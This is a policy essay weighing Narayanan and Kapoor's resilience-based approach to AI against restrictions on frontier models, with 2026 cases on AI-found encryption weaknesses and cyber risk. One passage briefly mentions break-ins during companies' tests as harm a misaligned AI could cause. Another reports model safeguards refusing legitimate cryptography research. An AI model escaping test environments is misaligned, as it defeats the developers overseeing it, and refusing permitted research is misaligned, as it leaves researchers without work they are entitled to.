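ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 increased doubts about this purely use-based approach, and politicians lost confidence in it before any catastrophe had tested it. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor the risks. The party that won the 2024 election had promised rules for frontier development, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. They propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers, which is consistent with Anderljung's earlier role leading *Frontier AI Regulation*.

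Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of use-based regulation is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Regulators could threaten to revoke licences only because they had required them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to object to licences for building models more than to licences for dangerous uses.

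When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually tell which company made it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation has worked much less well for social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms caused. Some uses of frontier models will be more like social media. For example, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn whether a model helped the attacker, or which one.

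### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model can't be the main defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model lacks. In their phishing example, an attacker might have a model scan social media, pick out employees who have posted personal details, and write each of them a friendly message. The attacker then uses any passwords the victims give away. Sales teams also collect public information and write persuasive emails, so the purpose is clear only from the attacker's own program, which connects the steps.

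A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests will therefore either block the sales team or fail to stop an attacker who makes each request look innocent. The developer could give the model more information about its users, but this would break the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. It would also create another store of private data that could be stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things, but they credit safety training with deterring casual attackers.

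The argument applies better to the early steps of the attack than to the last one, because a model can recognise that logging in with stolen passwords is wrong. A company that sells access to a model can also look for patterns across an account's requests. Attackers can get round this by using several accounts or an open model, so these safeguards will always miss some attacks. They can still be worth having if other defences stop some of the attacks they miss.

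The other defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are "downstream", meaning they act where an attack would do its damage. For phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For cyberattacks, defenders can find and repair software flaws. For biological weapons, suppliers can check who is buying dangerous materials. AI can strengthen many of these defences, so restricting it could hurt defenders while determined attackers train their own systems.

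### Why they expect restrictions to fail

The techniques for building capable models are widely known, and even a very expensive training run is cheap for a national government. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and as training gets cheaper, a government would have to watch more data centres to enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions would have to become increasingly harsh to keep working.

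They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a government's main protection is keeping powerful models away from dangerous people, one theft of model weights or one cheaper training method could remove that protection everywhere. They expect such policies to concentrate the market, which would add to the problem.

The objection that restrictions are hard to enforce applies more strongly to governments than to ordinary criminals. Few criminals can train a frontier model, so most depend on one built by someone else. A rule that binds the developer can therefore keep a new ability from criminals who would never apply for a licence, at least until an equally capable open model appears. Relying on restrictions alone would create a single point of failure, but adding other defences can reduce that danger without removing the restrictions.

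Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation broadly enough to include making a model forget abilities that can be used for both good and harm. Moonshot did something similar when it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then published the weights for anyone to use. The removal probably made the model less useful to defenders, but it seems unlikely to have made society less resilient, because defenders could still use a more capable rival model from DeepSeek.

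### Four groups of resilience policies

The essay draws on a framework by Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens with four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, imposing liability after harm, and building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI are too hard to identify before people use it for the first two to work well. They prefer liability, but note that it can be difficult to prove what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage development. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

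- Protecting society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge and institutions that other defences need, through research on AI risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Preparing directly for AI's dangers, with early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
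- Spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, through competition, open models, access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to stay ready to change course. But nobody could recall the open models that had already been released.

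Much of SB 53 counts as resilience policy under this classification, because it requires transparency and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Someone who favours resilience can therefore also support a frontier safety law. The disagreement is mainly about laws that could stop a developer from building or releasing a model.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts part of the "normal technology" view but not its conclusions about safety. In their reply, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees AI's effects on jobs have been gradual. But he thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" rules, including bans on releasing products the government considers too dangerous.

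Thompson didn't define the term, so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone expects rather than harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

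They treat these as matters of degree. The more strongly an intervention shows them, the better its justification needs to be. Three common proposals compare as follows:

| Mark | Reporting duty | Testing before release | Licence to build or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Yes, but it stops no release | Yes, and it may delay a release | Yes, and it may prevent a release |
| Restricts people not responsible for the harm | Slightly, through paperwork | Moderately, through cost and delay | Heavily, including people who wanted to use the model |
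| Bypasses normal government | No, if a legislature passes it | Only if officials impose it without a law | Only if officials impose it without a law |

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release can be a mild measure. They put a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing low on their scale and say well-run tests could give defenders more time. They worry much more about licences, which would give a government ongoing power over what companies may publish.

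Whether an intervention bypasses normal government depends on who adopts it. A licensing requirement that Congress approved after public debate would be less extraordinary than the same requirement imposed by the president. California's SB 1047 followed the normal process, passing the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Its critics could still object that it was precautionary and held developers responsible for other people's crimes.

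Some resilience policies share these features. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would burden innocent suppliers and customers to prevent an attack that may never come. This is probably a good policy, because it is cheap and narrowly targeted. We can use these features to judge how much justification a rule needs, but we still have to weigh its benefits against its burdens.

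### Nuclear material, bug-finding tools and encryption

People who favour restrictions often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

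Advanced chips are a partial exception, since training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. But while every new bomb needs its own nuclear material, anyone can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Chip controls may therefore slow a rival's next model but can't stop people from using an open model that already exists.

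They prefer a comparison with fuzzers, programs that automatically find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they understood their own systems better and could fix the flaws they found. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools.

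The comparison is helpful, but a fuzzer usually just finds a crash, and a skilled person must then work out how to exploit it. Frontier models can do much of that work, as Kimi K3's simulated attack on a corporate network showed. If a shortage of skilled attackers used to limit the damage from freely available tools, that limit is now weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes caused harm. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and think government action might have reduced the harm.

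Encryption is their main example of a restriction that governments were right to abandon. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and proposed backdoors that would let it read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually removed these controls, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

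Encryption mostly protects people, however, while a model that can hack helps both attackers and defenders, so the encryption precedent is better evidence against restricting defensive tools than against restricting frontier models in general. Kapoor and Narayanan also give an example on the other side, in which Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. These precedents support their advice not to restrict new technologies automatically, but they don't show which ones to restrict.

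### The 2026 dispute over cryptography research

The encryption argument resumed in 2026, this time over AI that can find weaknesses in encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Another attack worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

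*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about surprisingly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Some officials feared that China might steal the results. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

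Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

Accounts of the NSA's role differ. Grubbs (*Un cri de cœur chiffré*, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive research, limits on what commercial users could do, and privileged access to discoveries for itself. Barrett (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026) wrote on 8 December that the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

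Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing this research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts, however, that researchers may need to delay publishing a discovery that threatens systems in use. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

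The events of 2026 support much of her argument. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other laboratories could too. The attack on HAWK exposed a problem before any system relied on the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world was already replacing its encryption standards.

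Castro (2026) warned in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the proposed limits on this research could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts also thought controls would harm national security. But Grubbs reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

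The best reply to Goldwasser is that a discovery can be stolen. If China would need two years to find a weakness on its own but could steal it from an American company next month, the company's early discovery might make people less safe. The risk of theft is a reason to protect the results, as the companies say they are doing. It is a reason to pause research only if they can't keep the results secure, and even then a pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that a rival may already know about.

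The dispute also shows how hard it is for a model to tell good purposes from bad ones. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that Anthropic has banned customers from using Claude to "develop novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". The company admits that its new safeguards may block some legitimate work, including the design of new encryption and research in number theory. It expects them to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions with its Opus models, but those sessions could still be a large share of cryptographers' work with those models.

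Grubbs says colleagues were already having ordinary academic requests refused. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers can't get. He fears the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot". In the 1990s, though, the government tried to keep strong encryption from the public, while in 2026 the NSA is telling people to adopt stronger encryption. The closer parallel is the NSA's reported wish for privileged access to discoveries, which could leave it aware of weaknesses that others don't know about.

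VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the cooperation over encryption. If his account is right, the government has been restricting models before they cause any harm and without public rules, which may be the clearest case of an extraordinary intervention. The government would be easier to hold to account if it used a published legal power with a right of appeal, such as the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act.

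### Whether defences can keep up

Hospitals, schools and small businesses may take years to replace old software, while new attack methods spread in months. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned businesses about AI-enabled attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

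Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning in August. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of these companies sell the models that create the danger, or security products to protect against it, so they have reasons to emphasise the urgency. But their letter, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also said that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

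The move to post-quantum encryption shows that preparing defences early is useful but slow. Governments developed the new standards because they feared quantum computers, and the standards turned out to be unaffected by the weaknesses AI found. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a policy that helps whatever the source of the danger. But the standards protect only those who have adopted them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money, expertise and an urgent reason to act, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and a small hospital will probably take longer.

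Some attacks also favour the attacker, who may need only one success while the defender has to stop every attempt. If defenders block 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This may be tolerable for ordinary fraud, where each success does limited damage. But one successful attack with a contagious virus could be a disaster, and immunising people takes longer than updating software.

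For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose stopping an attack before anyone releases a virus. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI. They are a good answer to the threat as long as the physical steps remain difficult. If AI made those steps much easier, or helped people avoid the screened suppliers, more of the protection would have to come from the models.

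Rules about use also don't cover harm that starts inside a developer's own systems. The 2026 break-ins happened during companies' tests, and the encryption findings came from unreleased models, so a law that covered only products would have applied to neither. Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger defences at the target to help against a misaligned AI as well as a criminal, and better security might have stopped the break-ins. But only the developers could have kept their test environments off the internet, and a resilience policy wouldn't require them to.

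### How restriction can buy time

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run". Companies already do this. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and at first gave only trusted testers its most powerful cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Trusted defenders can use this time to find and repair flaws before others get the same abilities.

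How much this helps depends on how fast they work. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months, and attackers get a new ability *t* months after defenders do. The share of systems still vulnerable at that point is

2^(−t/h)

| Speed of repair | No delay | 5-month delay | 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 12 months | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Half every 2 months | 100% | 18% | 6% |

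The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones in hacking by a range that includes five months. With a five-month lag, slow defenders would have 75 percent of their systems exposed. A restriction that extended the lag to eight months would reduce this to 63 percent, while faster repair would reduce it to 18 percent with no extra delay. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that resilience should be the priority if restriction can add only a few months.

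If attackers got a new ability at the same time as defenders, every system would be vulnerable at that moment, however fast defenders worked afterwards. Defenders now have a head start partly because companies keep their best models closed. If companies published the weights immediately, defenders would lose that head start. Restriction and resilience therefore make each other more valuable, at least for flaws that defenders can repair.

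Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will keep asking for more power as models improve, and they challenge supporters of restricting models to say where they would stop. A law could partly address this concern by setting an expiry date and requiring officials to justify any extension. The FRONTIER Act's temporary suspensions have the kind of limit Kapoor and Narayanan ask for, though officials could renew them repeatedly.

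### Who will pay for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have an "underwhelming" record of building resilience, which they blame on decades of accumulated procedures and opportunities to block action. Building resilience would require Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their own security. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

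This helps explain why presidents might prefer restrictions, but Congress has been slow to act on those too. It hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it hasn't required even the transparency and auditing that both sides support. The political difficulty therefore applies to most new AI laws, whichever side proposes them.

Resilience also has a funding problem that better procedures wouldn't solve. A hospital that improves its security pays the full cost, but patients, insurers and other hospitals on the same network share the benefit. The hospital will tend to spend too little unless a government pays for security or requires it. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A similar tax could pay for security at hospitals and schools without restricting what the companies release.

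Resilience is a weak reason to reject other measures until someone funds it. If a legislator votes against a restriction because better defences would be more effective, but then doesn't fund those defences, the public gets neither. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions.

Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work favourably for Jotwell, thinks they rely too much on resilience and say too little about the power of a few technology companies. Resilience could add to that power. If every hospital bought AI defences from the same three companies, those companies would earn more, and one flaw in their models could expose thousands of hospitals at once. Governments could reduce this danger by paying for defences from several suppliers, including ones that use open models.

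### Whether AI is a normal technology

Some critics reject the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. An article in Prospect is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor but objects that their word "normal" suggests AI behaves in ways people can understand. Its example is a fault that disrupted most answers from xAI's chatbot Grok for about a day. Ohm likes the word because it puts the burden of proof on people who predict something unprecedented.

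In a longer critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and reveals little about the technology. She also rejects the claim that people working with AI will remain more capable than AI alone. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat the best computers for some years, but by about 2013 the humans added nothing.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can help test their view. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. By 2026, AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which casts doubt on that prediction. They also thought there were few mental tasks at which AI would far surpass humans the way it has in chess. AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem and its discoveries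 in cryptography suggest that mathematics may become one of those tasks.

Their economic argument has held up better. They expected new abilities to change the economy slowly, because businesses have to build products and reorganise their work, and Thompson agreed that this was still true in May 2026. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. The encryption findings show how quickly an ability can matter, since models that no customer had used led the government to call for immediate changes to systems across the country.

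Rapid progress makes it harder both to restrict models and to strengthen society's defences. Defenders have less time to prepare for each new ability, and a restriction on one model loses its value sooner as others catch up. If progress continues at the pace of 2026, a government that relies on slow improvements to its defences or takes two years to pass a law about a particular model will probably fall behind.

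It is possible to reject the "normal technology" premise without supporting restrictions. oliviahelens thinks AI will be far more transformative than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but she suggests that some of their policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is unusually dangerous, defenders need powerful AI even more, and slowing them while attackers advance would be a serious mistake. She would also put much more effort into keeping AI under control, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an engineering problem developers can manage.
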